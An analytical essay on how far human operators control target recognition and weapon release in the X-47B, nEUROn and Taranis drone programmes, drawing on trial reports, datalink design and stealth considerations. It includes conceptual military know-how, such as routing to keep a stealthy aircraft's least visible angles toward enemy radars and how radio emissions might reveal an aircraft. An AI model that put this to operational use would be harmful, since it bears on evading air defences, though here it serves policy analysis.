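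The first landing followed on 10 July. According to NAVAIR's *Unmanned X-47B makes historic landing aboard USS George H.W. Bush*, the aircraft flew for 35 minutes from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland, caught the third cable and stopped in less than 350 feet. The crew launched it again, and it landed a second time, catching the second cable according to Defense Media Network's *Details of the X-47B’s First Autonomous Carrier Landing* (2013).

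The third attempt failed, and early reports disagreed about who had stopped it. Military.com's *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) reported that the crew told the aircraft to abort after one of its navigation computers failed. Officers gave a fuller account the next day, reported in Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013). The aircraft was about four miles behind the ship, with its hook and landing gear down, when one computer's result differed from those of the other two. The software broke off the approach without human input. The aircraft flew past the ship and reported the fault, and its controllers then ordered it to land ashore at Wallops Island, Virginia.

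The second account is more convincing, because it separates the two decisions and comes from the officers who reviewed the flight. It also shows that Popular Science overstated human awareness in writing that people "always know exactly" what the aircraft is doing. The controllers had approved the rule in advance, but they learned only afterwards that the software had applied it.

On 15 July the Navy sent the other X-47B to the ship, but it turned back because of a minor problem with test instruments. The carrier then returned to port, and FlightGlobal noted that the programme had missed its goal of at least three arrested carrier landings. Captain Jaime Engdahl, the programme manager, had said on 10 July that his team had met all its major objectives.

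NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* lists 16 approaches at sea, including five planned wave-off tests, nine touch-and-go landings and two arrested landings. The team had also made more than 160 approaches and six arrested landings ashore. The two arrested landings at sea prove that the system could work, but they are too few to give a good estimate of how often it would fail in service. The unplanned abort is also useful evidence, because the software stopped a landing for a real fault.

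In August 2014 the X-47B worked alongside crewed aircraft on USS Theodore Roosevelt. In its last trial, on 22 April 2015, it became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel in flight, taking on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a converted airliner after five practice contacts. NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* describes the X-47B exchanging messages with equipment aboard the tanker and steering its probe into a basket at the end of a hose. The programme's deputy manager said the refuelling used command and navigation processes similar to those for the carrier landings.

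### No weapon carried or released

The X-47B had two weapons bays, each of which could have held a 2,000-pound bomb. *X-47, J-UCAS Overview* (Ludwig, 2005), a briefing on the earlier joint programme, listed about a dozen weapons the aircraft might carry, from satellite-guided bombs to air-to-air missiles.

The Navy never used that capacity. Its contract notice ruled out weapons from the start, and Engdahl repeated in August 2013 that the aircraft would not be armed, according to Military.com's *Navy: X-47B Drone Won’t Be a Killer* (2013). Popular Science reported that the bays had held only ballast and flight-data recording equipment. That article predates the last two years of flying, but the Navy and the trade press describe only deck work and refuelling in that period. Northrop Grumman's summary, *X-47B UCAS* (2015), also describes the programme's purpose as launching from and landing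 on a carrier.

The X-47B trials therefore never tested the approval of an attack. The Navy's statements about human control concerned flying, except for a promise about the armed aircraft that was meant to follow.

### Why landing on a ship says nothing about choosing a target

The ship helps the aircraft land by transmitting its exact position and movement, and the tanker in the 2015 trial cooperated in the same way. An air defence crew, by contrast, hides, moves, switches off its radar and may set out decoys, so an aircraft looking for such a target has to identify objects from incomplete sensor data.

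A landing is also easier to check than a decision to attack. Testers can measure a landing's error as the distance from the intended point, and engineers can repeat the landing thousands of times in simulation. There is no comparable measure for deciding whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, or whether attacking it would put too many civilians at risk. The Los Angeles Times quoted Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, as saying that a weapon's ability to tell lawful targets from others would depend entirely on its sensors and programming.

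The X-47B was poorly equipped to identify targets. Defense Industry Daily noted that its targeting sensors were still undecided because they were not the focus of the programme. The instruments that Popular Science listed, such as GPS receivers, altimeters and gyroscopes, mostly measured the aircraft's own position and motion, although some of the equipment was classified. The aircraft could not read a sailor's hand signals at close range, so it could not have identified a hidden missile site.

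The trials showed that software could handle much of the flying a strike would need, including taking the aircraft to a distant point, refueling on the way, and bringing it back. These abilities make an uncrewed strike aircraft more practical, though they fall far short of deciding what to attack.

### The campaigners' warning and the Navy's reply

Campaigners saw the X-47B as a step towards weapons that choose their own targets. On the day of the first landing, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch asked on Twitter whether the aircraft was a "precursor to fully autonomous weapons", as Common Dreams (2013) reported. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* states that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist but that technology was moving rapidly towards them, and gives the X-47B's take-offs and landings as an example.

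Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, told the Los Angeles Times that a robot cannot be held accountable for a wrongful killing. He argued that it would be hard to say whether the commander, the politician who authorized its use or the manufacturer was to blame.

*Robotic Planes* (2012), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether a plane that flies itself, like the X-47B, counts as a robotic weapon if a person makes the targeting decisions. It also noted that press coverage treated greater autonomy in non-lethal systems as the start of a slippery slope.

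The Navy's Engdahl replied that the X-47B would carry no weapons. Its planned successor would be armed, but navy officers insisted that it would release weapons "only" at a human's direction, the Guardian reported in a passage reproduced by Common Dreams.

The campaigners were right that the X-47B was a precursor of armed aircraft. The programme's stated aim included "penetrating strike capability", and its first manager called it a critical step towards future naval combat aircraft. The trials gave the campaigners no evidence that the Navy was working on software to select targets. The datalink is a stronger basis for their concern. Once software flies the aircraft, getting a person's approval to attack becomes one of the last reasons to transmit, and a commander who wants the aircraft to stay hidden has a motive to drop that step. The officers' promise ruled this out as policy, but they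 did not explain how a stealthy aircraft would contact an operator for direction.

### A stealthy shape on an aircraft that was not fully stealthy

The X-47B looked like a stealth bomber, with no tail and an engine intake on top of the body, but it did not meet all the stealth goals, as Francis had conceded in 2004. The Navy later asked only for a "low observable relevant" aircraft. According to Defense Industry Daily, this meant that the aircraft's shape had to reflect stealth requirements, but it did not need the special coatings.

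Northrop Grumman built only two X-47Bs, though it had planned a third. In Ludwig's 2005 briefing, the first aircraft would test carrier operations, the second would test the mission equipment, and only the third would be the complete version, with low-observable features and mission systems.

Ludwig's plan included a refuelling probe that would retract behind doors aligned with the aircraft's edges, an arrangement that limits radar reflections. The X-47B that refuelled in 2015 had a fixed probe sticking out into the airflow. This was reasonable for a refuelling test, but the aircraft was unsuited to evading enemy radar in that configuration.

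### UCLASS: a strike aircraft or a patrol aircraft?

The Navy wanted to follow the X-47B with an operational aircraft, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). Northrop Grumman, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics prepared designs. *X-47B* (Dillow, 2013) summarised leaked Navy requirements for the aircraft to operate up to 2,000 nautical miles from the carrier with a 3,000-pound payload. The requirements also called for it to maintain two surveillance patrols at 600 nautical miles, or one at 1,200, without refuelling.

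The name combined two jobs that called for different aircraft. Supporters of a penetrating version wanted a stealthy aircraft that could strike inside defended airspace without risking a pilot. They also argued that its range would let carriers stay further from land-based missiles such as China's DF-21. Representative Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said in CSBA's *U.S. Navy Makes Aviation History with Carrier Drone Launch* that carriers would need aircraft with more range, persistence, stealth and payload as enemy defences spread.

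Defense Industry Daily reported that the strike role was shrinking and that the Navy was publicly describing surveillance as the main mission, which put it at odds with Congress. The site suggested that a surveillance aircraft would be less threatening to the Navy's future crewed aircraft. It also expected the change to favour General Atomics, whose design had a conventional shape, over three competitors with stealthier flying wings.

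In April 2015 NAVAIR still named UCLASS as the Navy's next uncrewed carrier aircraft. The Navy then dropped the surveillance-and-strike design, along with the argument over its stealth, and asked for a tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray. Northrop Grumman left the competition in 2017, Lockheed Martin discarded its earlier design, and Boeing won. The Stingray will carry up to 15,000 pounds of fuel for the carrier's crewed fighters and can also do some surveillance. In June 2021 a test aircraft became the first uncrewed tanker to refuel a crewed aircraft.

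The leaked requirements, as Dillow summarised them, covered range, payload and endurance but not the operator's link. The table sets out what can be inferred about that link from each mission. Everything in its last two columns is inferred this way, except the X-47B's link range and the location of the MQ-25's operators aboard the carrier.

| Option | Mission | What it implied for the link | Pressure to stay silent |
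|---|---|---|---|
| X-47B | Land on a carrier and refuel in the air | Direct link with a range of at least 50 nautical miles | None in the trials |
| UCLASS for surveillance | Patrol 600 to 1,200 nautical miles away | Satellite or relay aircraft, with frequent images | Low outside enemy air defences |
| UCLASS for penetrating strike | Attack defended targets up to 2,000 nautical miles away | Satellite or relay aircraft, with a picture for each approval unless another source supplied it | High |
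| MQ-25 | Refuel the carrier's aircraft | Commands and status messages to and from operators aboard the carrier | Low in friendly airspace |

Both versions of UCLASS would have flown well beyond the direct radio horizon of about 240 nautical miles. A surveillance aircraft has to transmit because its purpose is to provide images. A strike aircraft could stay silent for much of its mission if people chose a fixed target before take-off, but a mobile target found on the way would raise the same problem as in the X-45A's planned attack. The tanker has no weapon to release, so the Navy could put an uncrewed aircraft on its carriers without solving that problem.

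## nEUROn: the aircraft recognises targets and a person approves the attack

nEUROn had to distinguish a target from its surroundings, which the X-47B never had to do. nEUROn's developers wanted an aircraft that could recognise a ground target with its own sensor and software, then request a person's permission to attack. The nEUROn trials are therefore more relevant than the Navy's X-47B trials to the question of who decides to attack, although little has been published about their results.

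### Six countries and four goals

Dassault Aviation and its partners listed four main goals in slides for an aerospace congress in 2014:

- very low radar and infrared signatures
- autonomous flight under airworthiness rules similar to the European code for light aircraft
- delivery of a weapon against a ground target from an internal bay
- automatic detection and recognition of relocatable ground targets with an optical sensor, while the aircraft itself stayed undetected

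Crews can move a relocatable target between sites, but it stays still while operating, as many missile launchers do. The internal bay was new for Europe, whose combat aircraft carried bombs outside the body, where they reflect radar.

The budget was about €400 million. France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, required every participating government to contribute, and Dassault gave about half of the work to partners in the other five countries.

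| Company | Country | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Aviation | France | Overall design, flight control, stealth features, flight tests |
| Thales | France | Datalinks |
| Alenia Aermacchi, now part of Leonardo | Italy | Infrared sensor, weapons bay and its targeting system |
| Saab | Sweden | Main fuselage, avionics, software that keeps the aircraft inside permitted airspace |
| EADS-CASA, later part of Airbus | Spain | Wings, ground station, datalink integration |
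| Hellenic Aerospace Industry | Greece | Rear fuselage and exhaust |
| RUAG | Switzerland | Wind-tunnel tests, connection between aircraft and weapon |

A request for approval thus started in Italian software, travelled over French radios and reached an operator at a Spanish-built station.

Dassault Aviation wrote in 2012 that the programme was meant to demonstrate technical solutions "but not to perform military missions". The company listed "the place of the human factor within the mission loop" among the main technological challenges, so the operator's role was an engineering problem as well as a policy question.

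### A low signature and a sensor that does not transmit

The partners' slides give nEUROn's signature as a thousandth to a hundredth of that of a "legacy combat aircraft", without specifying the older aircraft, the radar frequency or the viewing angle. If the figure refers to radar cross section, the fourth-root rule gives a detection range 18 to 32 per cent of the older aircraft's. A radar that detected the older aircraft at 200 kilometres would detect nEUROn at 36 to 63 kilometres.

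The DGA measured the signature in 2013 in a chamber near Rennes whose walls absorb echoes. The partners stressed that they had put the flying aircraft in the chamber, not a mock-up. Gaps, doors and antennas on a real aircraft add reflections that a smooth model lacks. According to Dassault Aviation's *Programme Milestones*, the agency repeated the measurement in late 2016 and early 2017, after more than 130 flights, again with "excellent" results. This is some evidence that the stealth features survive regular flying, though the claim comes from the manufacturer and includes no numbers.

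Antennas received special attention, as they had on Taranis. The partners' diagram of the places that needed stealth treatment marks the antennas, sensor window, air intake and doors. A photograph in AINonline's *Neuron Program Completes Stealth Test Flights* (2015) shows additional treatment on the antenna and access doors for the flights in Italy.

The infrared sensor sits behind a window level with the aircraft's skin. It detects heat from the target, so it can take a picture without transmitting. The X-45A's planned attack would have used radar for the same job, and an enemy receiver can detect radar signals. Dassault described its own approach as "to see without being seen". The aircraft must still transmit to send the picture to a person.

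Cloud and fog block much of the heat radiation that an infrared sensor detects, and a vehicle whose engine has been off for hours may be hardly warmer than the ground. Radar works in both conditions.

### From the sensor image to the firing authorization

The partners' slides and the companies' statements each describe parts of the attack system. Together they give the following sequence:

1. The infrared sensor takes images of the ground.
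2. Software detects an object in the images and recognises it as a target.
3. The aircraft sends the image of the recognised target to the ground station.
4. The operator confirms the target and authorizes firing.
5. The aircraft attacks.

The slides list "target confirmation and firing authorization" among the actions that are always under the control of the operators at the ground station, which puts an operator in the loop for weapon release.

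In step 4 of the slides, the operator makes two decisions. To confirm the target, he has to judge whether the software has identified the object in the picture correctly. To authorize firing, he also has to judge whether to attack it now, which depends on things the picture may not show, such as people nearby or a change in orders.

The operator can reject a false alarm, but he cannot correct an omission, because he never sees an object that the software has missed. An infrared image taken from far away may show little more than a warm shape. An operator who is unsure what it is is likely to rely on the software, because he knows it has already recognised a target in the picture.

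nEUROn's sensor could also work as an ordinary reconnaissance camera. In that mode the operator picked points of interest, or the system locked on to objects that stood out strongly from the background, and the ground station received the images in real time. A person then had more influence over what the sensor looked at, but needed a link that stayed busy for longer.

Publicity about nEUROn used the word "autonomous" loosely. One slide has the phrase "Autonomous recognition and attack system" above a line that reserves authorization to fire for the operator. Dassault's English pages list "autonomous reconnaissance of ground targets" among the goals. This is probably a loose translation of the fourth goal above, since the French word *reconnaissance* also means recognition.

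The companies consistently said that a person would approve the attack. UPI (2011) reported that the Italian weapons bay would allow the system to fire on a target "following ground station commander approval". Four years later, AINonline quoted Alenia Aermacchi on "an attack approval request to the ground station commander" before the launch. Both accounts rely on Italian industry and do not independently confirm how the software behaved.

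Alenia's descriptions differ on which steps were stealthy. In the version AINonline quotes, the system detects and recognises the target "in stealth mode", then requests approval as a separate step. Leonardo's *nEUROn, the European UCAV technological demonstrator* claims "stealth modalities" for the whole sequence, including the request and the launch. The first claim is easy to believe because the sensor does not transmit. The second would require a radio message that an enemy is unlikely to detect, and the company did not explain how nEUROn would send it.

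Leonardo also lists "illumination" of the target among the system's functions. This normally means pointing a laser at the target so that a bomb can home in on the reflected light. Airforce Technology's *nEUROn UCAV* is consistent with this, as it lists the planned weapons as two laser-guided 250-kilogram bombs. A laser beam is much narrower than a radio signal, but a target with a laser warning receiver could detect it, so the last seconds of such an attack would also involve detectable emissions.

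### Evidence that the software recognised targets

The public evidence that the software worked comes from the Italian campaign of 2015. The DGA said in a 2016 announcement, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Drone NEURON*, that nEUROn had demonstrated its sensor and recognition algorithms at Decimomannu, an air base in Sardinia. Journal de l'Aviation reported the same. The DGA called the quality of the data remarkable but gave no success rate.

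These flights tested more than the X-45A's did, because nEUROn used its own sensor, while the X-45A probably reacted to signals that testers simulated. But the DGA did not say how many targets the software had to recognise or who had placed them. Leonardo's *Full success for the Neuron flight test campaign at Decimomannu* (2015) counts 12 sorties in Italy and describes them as checks of the radar and infrared signatures. If some of those sorties also tested target recognition, the test was small.

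A campaign of that size can establish little about how reliably the software recognises targets. If each of the 12 sorties tested recognition once, a system that is right only 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 12 about once in 20 attempts. Testers would need 29 successes in a row to show, at the same level of confidence, that the true rate is at least 90 per cent. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so flights over the same range against the same few vehicles would provide less evidence than their number suggests.

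The DGA did not give a false-alarm rate either, which matters more as the number of harmless objects grows. For example, if a search zone held two missile launchers and 200 other vehicles, and the software recognised both launchers but also mislabelled 5 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers, it would send the operator 12 images, ten of them wrong. Human approval would then be the main safeguard against attacking a lorry, and its value would depend on how well the operator could tell launchers from other vehicles in the images.

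Software that recognises objects in images is hard to tune. A strict threshold makes it miss targets that are partly hidden or look unusual, while a loose one produces more false alarms. Infrared images make this harder because the same vehicle looks different with a hot engine, after a cold night or in full sun.

In addition to flight tests, the partners created large sets of synthetic images, varying the scene and the properties of the sensor, to estimate how often the software would detect and recognise a target. This method covers far more situations than a test range can, but its results are only as good as the simulation, and a real enemy would use camouflage and decoys that the designers may not have thought of.

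### The ground station and the two datalinks

Two operators ran nEUROn from a transportable shelter the size of a 20-foot container, without a stick or throttle. The aircraft taxied, took off, followed its flight plan and landed by itself. The plan set the position and time of each point. The operators cleared steps such as starting the engine and taking off. They could also change the route or order a new speed or direction, for example when air traffic control asked for one. The partners called this "supervised autonomy", which corresponds to being on the loop for the flight.

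The aircraft could also replan its route in flight when a new target or threat appeared. According to the slides, this information came from military command networks through the ground station, so the aircraft did not have to detect the change itself. It could receive the update without transmitting.

The station recorded all voice communications and critical data, probably for flight safety. In an armed successor, the same recordings would show who authorized an attack and what that person had been told.

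Thales' *A Laureate Award for the nEUROn programme* describes two radio links, one in Ku band (roughly 12 to 18 gigahertz) and the other in the much lower V/UHF band. Together they carried commands to the aircraft and sent images and video back. Airforce Technology adds that the faster Ku-band link followed a NATO standard, STANAG 7085, and could carry commands and status data as well as pictures. The slower V/UHF link served as a secure channel.

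Thales explained that using two bands makes the aircraft much less sensitive to deliberate or accidental interference. Jamming one band does not automatically cut the other. The benefit Thales described is reliability, and it did not claim that the arrangement made the aircraft harder to detect.

The two bands expose an aircraft differently because a small antenna can form a narrow beam at Ku-band frequencies, while one of similar size radiates in a much wider pattern in the V/UHF band.

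Engineers also had to plan for the loss of both links. The slides list "loss of data links" among the situations the aircraft handled on its own, along with holding patterns, recovery procedures and checking that it was still inside its authorized area. nEUROn flew from Istres, in a populated part of southern France, and planners set aside an uninhabited place where it could crash if everything else failed.

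These measures protected people on the ground in peacetime. The partners did not describe what an armed aircraft would do if it lost contact during an attack. The design does not allow it to fire without the operator's authorization. Once he has authorized the attack, the aircraft could in principle finish it without contact, as the X-45A could have, but he could no longer call it off.

### Choosing a route by the aircraft's least visible angles

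An aircraft's radar cross section varies with the direction of the radar. Designers of stealthy flying wings align the straight edges of the wings, doors and panels in a few shared directions, so that strong reflections leave in a few narrow beams and radars elsewhere receive very little. This makes the aircraft much easier to detect from some angles than from others.

To plan a route, mission planners can start with the known positions of enemy radars and a table of the aircraft's radar cross section at each angle. For each stretch of a possible route, software works out the aircraft's angle to each radar, looks up the cross section and calculates the range at which that radar could detect it. The planners then choose the route with the least exposure, which keeps the aircraft's least visible angles towards the most dangerous radars.

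The method works best against one radar in a known place. Two radars in different directions may require conflicting headings, and a mobile radar that appears during the mission can make the whole plan wrong. nEUROn's ability to replan in flight would help with a mobile radar if someone detected it and sent that information to the aircraft.

The angle that hides the aircraft best may not suit an attack. To get 30 kilometres closer to a radar while holding it at a constant angle from its nose, an aircraft has to fly 30 kilometres divided by the cosine of that angle.

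| Angle between the nose and the radar | Distance flown to get 30 km closer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 degrees | 173 km | 14.4 minutes |
| 45 degrees | 42 km | 3.5 minutes |

At 80 degrees the aircraft is almost side-on to the radar and circles inward very slowly. If the target is next to the radar, the aircraft has plenty of time to search for it. But the sensor has to look almost straight out to the side, and a window flush with the skin limits how far it can turn. The partners listed the field of view as something they had to optimise when fitting the sensor.

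At 45 degrees the target lies nearer the front of the aircraft and grows quickly in the image, which helps recognition. But search time drops by three-quarters, and a different side of the aircraft faces the radar, which may produce a stronger reflection.

To drop a bomb without an engine, the aircraft has to turn further towards the target and give up the angle that hid it. The bomb leaves with the aircraft's speed and direction, and its fins can correct only part of an error. A bomb released at 80 degrees would set off nearly at right angles to the target. After turning, the aircraft also has to open the doors of its weapons bay, which exposes more surfaces that reflect radar.

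The request for approval comes between the search and the attack, so the time the operator takes to answer affects the route. In 30 seconds the aircraft flies six kilometres, which brings it about one kilometre closer to the target on the 80-degree course and more than four on the 45-degree course. A side-on course therefore gives the operator more time to decide. If the answer is late, an aircraft that has already turned towards the target must either reach its release point without one or turn away and start again.

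### The bomb drop in Sweden

nEUROn released its first weapon on 2 September 2015 at the Vidsel test range in northern Sweden. Dassault's milestones describe a successful test firing of a 250-kilogram bomb from the internal bay. The DGA counted 123 flights in the first campaign, which ended that month. With 100 flights completed in France and 12 sorties in Italy, about 11 remained for Sweden, and these also had to cover signature tests for the Swedish defence ministry.

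Trade and company accounts described the drop in stronger terms than the milestones did. Dassault Aviation (2016) called it the aircraft's "first strike" in its annual results. EDR Magazine's *Dassault Aviation ends 2015 in high water* repeated the list of results with the words "using live bombs", which are not in Dassault's version. Dassault's milestones mention only one bomb. The magazine's wording is weak evidence against the usual description of the weapon as inert.

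The published accounts do not identify who authorized the release. Dassault says that its own teams operated nEUROn in all of these campaigns, so the operator at the ground station was probably a company employee rather than a serving officer. A release on a test range would also have needed clearance from the range's safety staff, which protects people on the ground and is different from a commander's judgement that a target is lawful and worth attacking.

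The accounts also do not mention the aircraft finding the target itself. The DGA linked the recognition trials to Italy and the weapon drop to Sweden, and the partners' 2014 test plan listed weapon release and mission experiments separately. The public record therefore describes flights that demonstrated target recognition and another flight in which the aircraft dropped a bomb, but no flight that went from recognition through approval to release.

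Dassault's claim about speed is similarly hard to check. In 2012 the company set the goal of releasing a weapon under the "very stringent tempo constraints of a fast decision loop". Dassault Aviation's *Aim of the programme* later listed this goal, in the same words, as achieved. Dassault did not say how many seconds the loop allowed or how many of those seconds the operator had, so it is impossible to tell whether he had time to examine a picture before approving the attack.

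In France, Dassault Aviation tested nEUROn's datalink in the first phase of flying, then ran radar and infrared trials against operational air defence systems in the second. In Italy, AINonline reported, nEUROn flew at various altitudes against ground radars and the radar of a Eurofighter Typhoon. These trials showed how well the aircraft hid from radar, but the companies did not report whether the defenders also listened for its datalinks, or whether the operators sent images and requests for approval during the flights.

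### Control from a Rafale or a Gripen

The developers also considered placing the operator in a crewed fighter. Airforce Technology states that nEUROn "is controlled" from ground stations and from control stations in aircraft such as the French Rafale or the Swedish Gripen. The present tense is probably wrong, because the partners' diagram of the system shows the aircraft, its communications, a ground control station, a flight-test room and air traffic control, but no cockpit station. Airforce Technology also says nEUROn has two engines, while the partners list one, so it is not a reliable guide to what they built.

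A fighter crew a few tens of kilometres away could receive the picture over a short link that needs much less power than one to a distant ground station. The crew could approve the attack even when the ground station was beyond the horizon, and might see some of the situation for themselves. But they would be flying their own aircraft in a dangerous area, and would have less time than two operators in a shelter to study an infrared image.

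The published flights with fighters tested other things. In March 2014 nEUROn flew in formation with a Rafale and a Falcon 7X business jet over the Mediterranean for an hour and 50 minutes, showing that it could fly safely close to crewed aircraft. According to Shephard's *France's DGA tests nEUROn in operational contexts* (2020), it later flew in several tactical configurations with five Rafales and an AWACS long-range radar aircraft to study how to use a stealthy combat drone and how to defend against one.

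Dassault did not report in either case that a Rafale crew gave nEUROn an order or approved a simulated attack. The company says the tests will benefit the stealthy combat drone that France announced in October 2024, which is meant to fly alongside the Rafale.

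## Taranis: the mission commander approves each target

In Britain's Taranis, much as in nEUROn, software looked for a target and a person decided whether to attack it. BAE Systems, which led the work, never dropped a weapon from the aircraft, but its engineers have publicly described how the software moved from searching to requesting approval. In 2016 the company presented a scenario in which a later aircraft stays silent until it needs permission to attack.

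### The official wording, 2006 to 2014

The Ministry of Defence stressed the software when it awarded the Taranis contract in December 2006. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer will spearhead UK industry effort in flying 8t combat demonstrator* quoted the ministry's aim to "integrate stealth technology around an intelligent, autonomous system". In Smiths Group's *Smiths Aerospace teams with BAE Systems* (2006), the supplier of the electrical power system described a "fully autonomous intelligent system". Neither text mentions an operator. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes Lord Drayson, the minister who announced the contract, as saying that Taranis would have "almost no need for operator input".

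The engineers planned from early on for a person to take part in the decision to attack. In AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring*, an article from about 2007, BAE's project director Christopher Allam described an aircraft that would taxi, take off, plot a course and locate its target without human interaction. It would then contact people on the ground, who would verify the target and approve the attack. Allam called the approach "variable autonomy" because the operator could take closer control at some points in a mission and merely supervise at others.

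Ministers and officials began to stress human control when they unveiled the aircraft in July 2010. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* presented Taranis as a test of whether Britain could develop the "first ever autonomous, stealth" combat aircraft. The ministry added that any such systems that entered service would "at all times" be under the control of military crews on the ground.

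The promise covered future aircraft in service and did not define "control". Taken literally, "at all times" is hard to combine with stealth, because a crew cannot tell what an aircraft is doing when it is not transmitting. On the most autonomous setting Allam described, the crew would control the aircraft for most of the flight only through limits they had set before take-off.

BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a leaflet from before the first flight, applies "at all times" to the demonstrator itself and gives the decision to attack to one person, the mission commander. It also lists fending off hostile attack among the aircraft's roles. An aircraft under attack may have only seconds to react, and BAE did not explain whether the commander would have to approve a weapon used in self-defence.

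By February 2014, after the first flights, the UK Ministry of Defence was describing Taranis as working "under the control of a human operator", but did not include the words "at all times". BAE Systems uses the same wording on its Taranis page. By contrast, the Independent's *The Few become none* reported the designers' boast that Taranis could search for and destroy targets without human intervention. Five months later, Chris Garside, an engineering director at BAE, told reporters that the aircraft could create its own path to a target but "seeks approval", according to AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014).

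Garside's account is more reliable, because he spoke on the record and it matches the one Allam gave in about 2007. The official emphasis moved from autonomy to control between 2006 and 2014, but the design the engineers described hardly changed.

### Three flight modes

Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, for about 15 minutes, at the Woomera test range in South Australia. AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016) reports a talk about the flights that three BAE engineers gave to the Royal Aeronautical Society that year. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, described three modes.

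| Mode | Who or what chose the path | Use in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | People, who set a series of waypoints before take-off | Take-off, general flying and landing |
| Autonomous | Software, inside a set box of airspace | Searching for targets and avoiding threats |
| Manual | A pilot on the ground | Backup, switched on once for 90 seconds as a check |

Automatic mode resembles an airliner's autopilot. Each waypoint is a three-dimensional position with instructions attached, such as a speed, an altitude, a turn radius or a command to raise or lower the landing gear. The second flight, which FlightGlobal dates to 17 August 2013, had 47 waypoints.

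Wiggall said that in autonomous mode the aircraft "thinks for itself". He meant that the software picked the route, since people had already fixed the area and the task. The aircraft could enter and leave this mode only at waypoints the planners had specified. Burt also quotes Wiggall as saying that Taranis could navigate by itself "within a boundary of set constraints".

Manual mode was meant for flying the aircraft back if something went wrong, and the team never needed it. It could help if the flight software malfunctioned, but not if the radio link failed, because the pilot's commands traveled over that link.

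AIN's report does not cover what Taranis would do after losing contact. To help meet the trials' safety standard of one "fatality" in a million flight hours, the engineers chose to fly over an uninhabited area, so they only had to prove the aircraft would stay inside it. An armed successor flying over enemy territory would need a different safeguard.

### Autonomous mode, from search to second attack

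Wiggall's account of a search and attack in autonomous mode gives this sequence:

1. Taranis reaches a set waypoint and begins to navigate by itself inside the box.
2. Its sensor searches for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters.
3. Software compares what the sensor finds with criteria that people specified in advance.
4. When it finds a match, the aircraft transmits an image to the ground station.
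5. The mission commander examines the image and approves or refuses the attack.
6. If the commander approves, the aircraft sets up an attack profile, the path it will fly to deliver the weapon, and carries out a simulated attack.
7. The aircraft assesses the damage.
8. It attacks again if necessary, but only with authorization.

The commander had to approve each attack (in the loop) but only supervised the search, with the ability to intervene (on the loop). People also shaped the outcome before take-off by setting the search area and the target criteria. A small search area over a military airfield contains fewer civilian objects that the software could mistake for targets than a large one over a populated region.

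Approving a vehicle as a target would depend far more on the quality of the image than approving an aircraft shelter. A shelter is a building, so planners can usually locate it before the mission, and the commander mainly has to check that the aircraft has found the right one. A vehicle may have moved since anyone last saw it and may not be military.

Accounts differ on whether the commander saw the attack profile before giving his approval. In FlightGlobal's *Taranis goes fully stealthy*, which reported Garside's 2014 briefing, the aircraft generated an attack profile and the operator approved it. In Wiggall's version, the aircraft set up the profile only after the commander had approved the target. A commander who sees the profile can judge the direction of the attack as well as the target, for example by checking what the bomb would hit if it overshot. Planning the attack before he approved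 it would also let the aircraft strike sooner afterwards. Garside and Wiggall may have been describing different trials, or one of the reporters may have simplified the order of events.

Repeat attacks add to the radio traffic. To authorize a second attack, a commander normally needs another image showing the damage from the first. He could avoid that by authorizing both attacks at once, and AIN's wording fits either procedure. In the mission Garside outlined, the aircraft also resumed searching after an attack, so each new target would bring another request for authorization.

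Allam said Taranis might transmit only when necessary, to save bandwidth or "maintain secrecy", or might stream sensor data continuously and ask for a decision. Airforce Technology reported that BAE would consider fitting Taranis with its image collection and exploitation system, which gathers and distributes good images over a very low-bandwidth link. BAE had tested this system at Woomera in late 2006 on HERTI, a surveillance drone with the same style of autonomous software as Taranis, and it had searched for targets by itself. None of the engineers' public accounts confirms that Taranis carried the system.

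The trials are good evidence that the sequence worked as a procedure, but they do not show how well the software recognised targets. BAE did not publish how many targets the software found, how many it missed or how often the commander refused approval. FlightGlobal reported that Taranis detected its target with "representative sensors", which could mean equipment similar to an operational sensor or a simulation of one.

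### Simulated threats and a crowded ground station

While Taranis searched, the test team inserted "pop-up" threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system, to see whether it would steer around them. The word "inserted" suggests that the team supplied the threats as data, as the X-45A's testers had done. If so, the team tested how the aircraft reacted to a missile site but not whether it could detect one. AIN did not report how well Taranis reacted.

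Neil Dawson, the chief test pilot, called the ground station "crowded". AIN listed six people who ran the flight: the mission commander, the pilot, a range safety officer, a flight test engineer, a sensor operator and an aircraft systems operator. Five more specialists monitored propulsion, flight control, air data, fuel and hydraulics. In total, eleven people staffed the flight of one aircraft, whereas the X-45 programme hoped that one person would supervise four.

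Most of the eleven were there because Taranis was a prototype, and a squadron would not need them. The specialists watching the engine and hydraulics needed a steady stream of data from the aircraft, and Dawson mentioned an onboard microphone that let the team in the ground station detect vibrations. Taranis was therefore probably transmitting for much of each test flight. Under strict emissions control, the people responsible for safety would have lost this data.

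The team also rehearsed every mission plan with the ground station connected to the real aircraft at Woomera. Dawson found the first flights "almost an anti-climax" because they matched the simulations so closely. Such rehearsal is sensible for a prototype, but it makes the trials an undemanding test of human judgement. A commander who has practised the mission probably knows roughly what the aircraft will show him, but in a war he would have to interpret an unfamiliar image while the aircraft was in danger.

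### Flush antennas and blocked signals

BAE introduced the stealth features in stages. In the first phase, Taranis had blade antennas and a long test probe on its nose that measured airspeed and other flight data. The engineers also recorded data from a flush version of the probe for comparison, and gradually brought in flush antennas. The flush probe and antennas were complete for the second phase, in late 2013 and early 2014. Garside had avoided saying whether the new antennas were flush or retractable, but the 2016 talk confirmed that they were flush.

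BAE claimed the second configuration made Taranis "virtually invisible to radar". The claim is about radar echoes, not the signals the aircraft sends.

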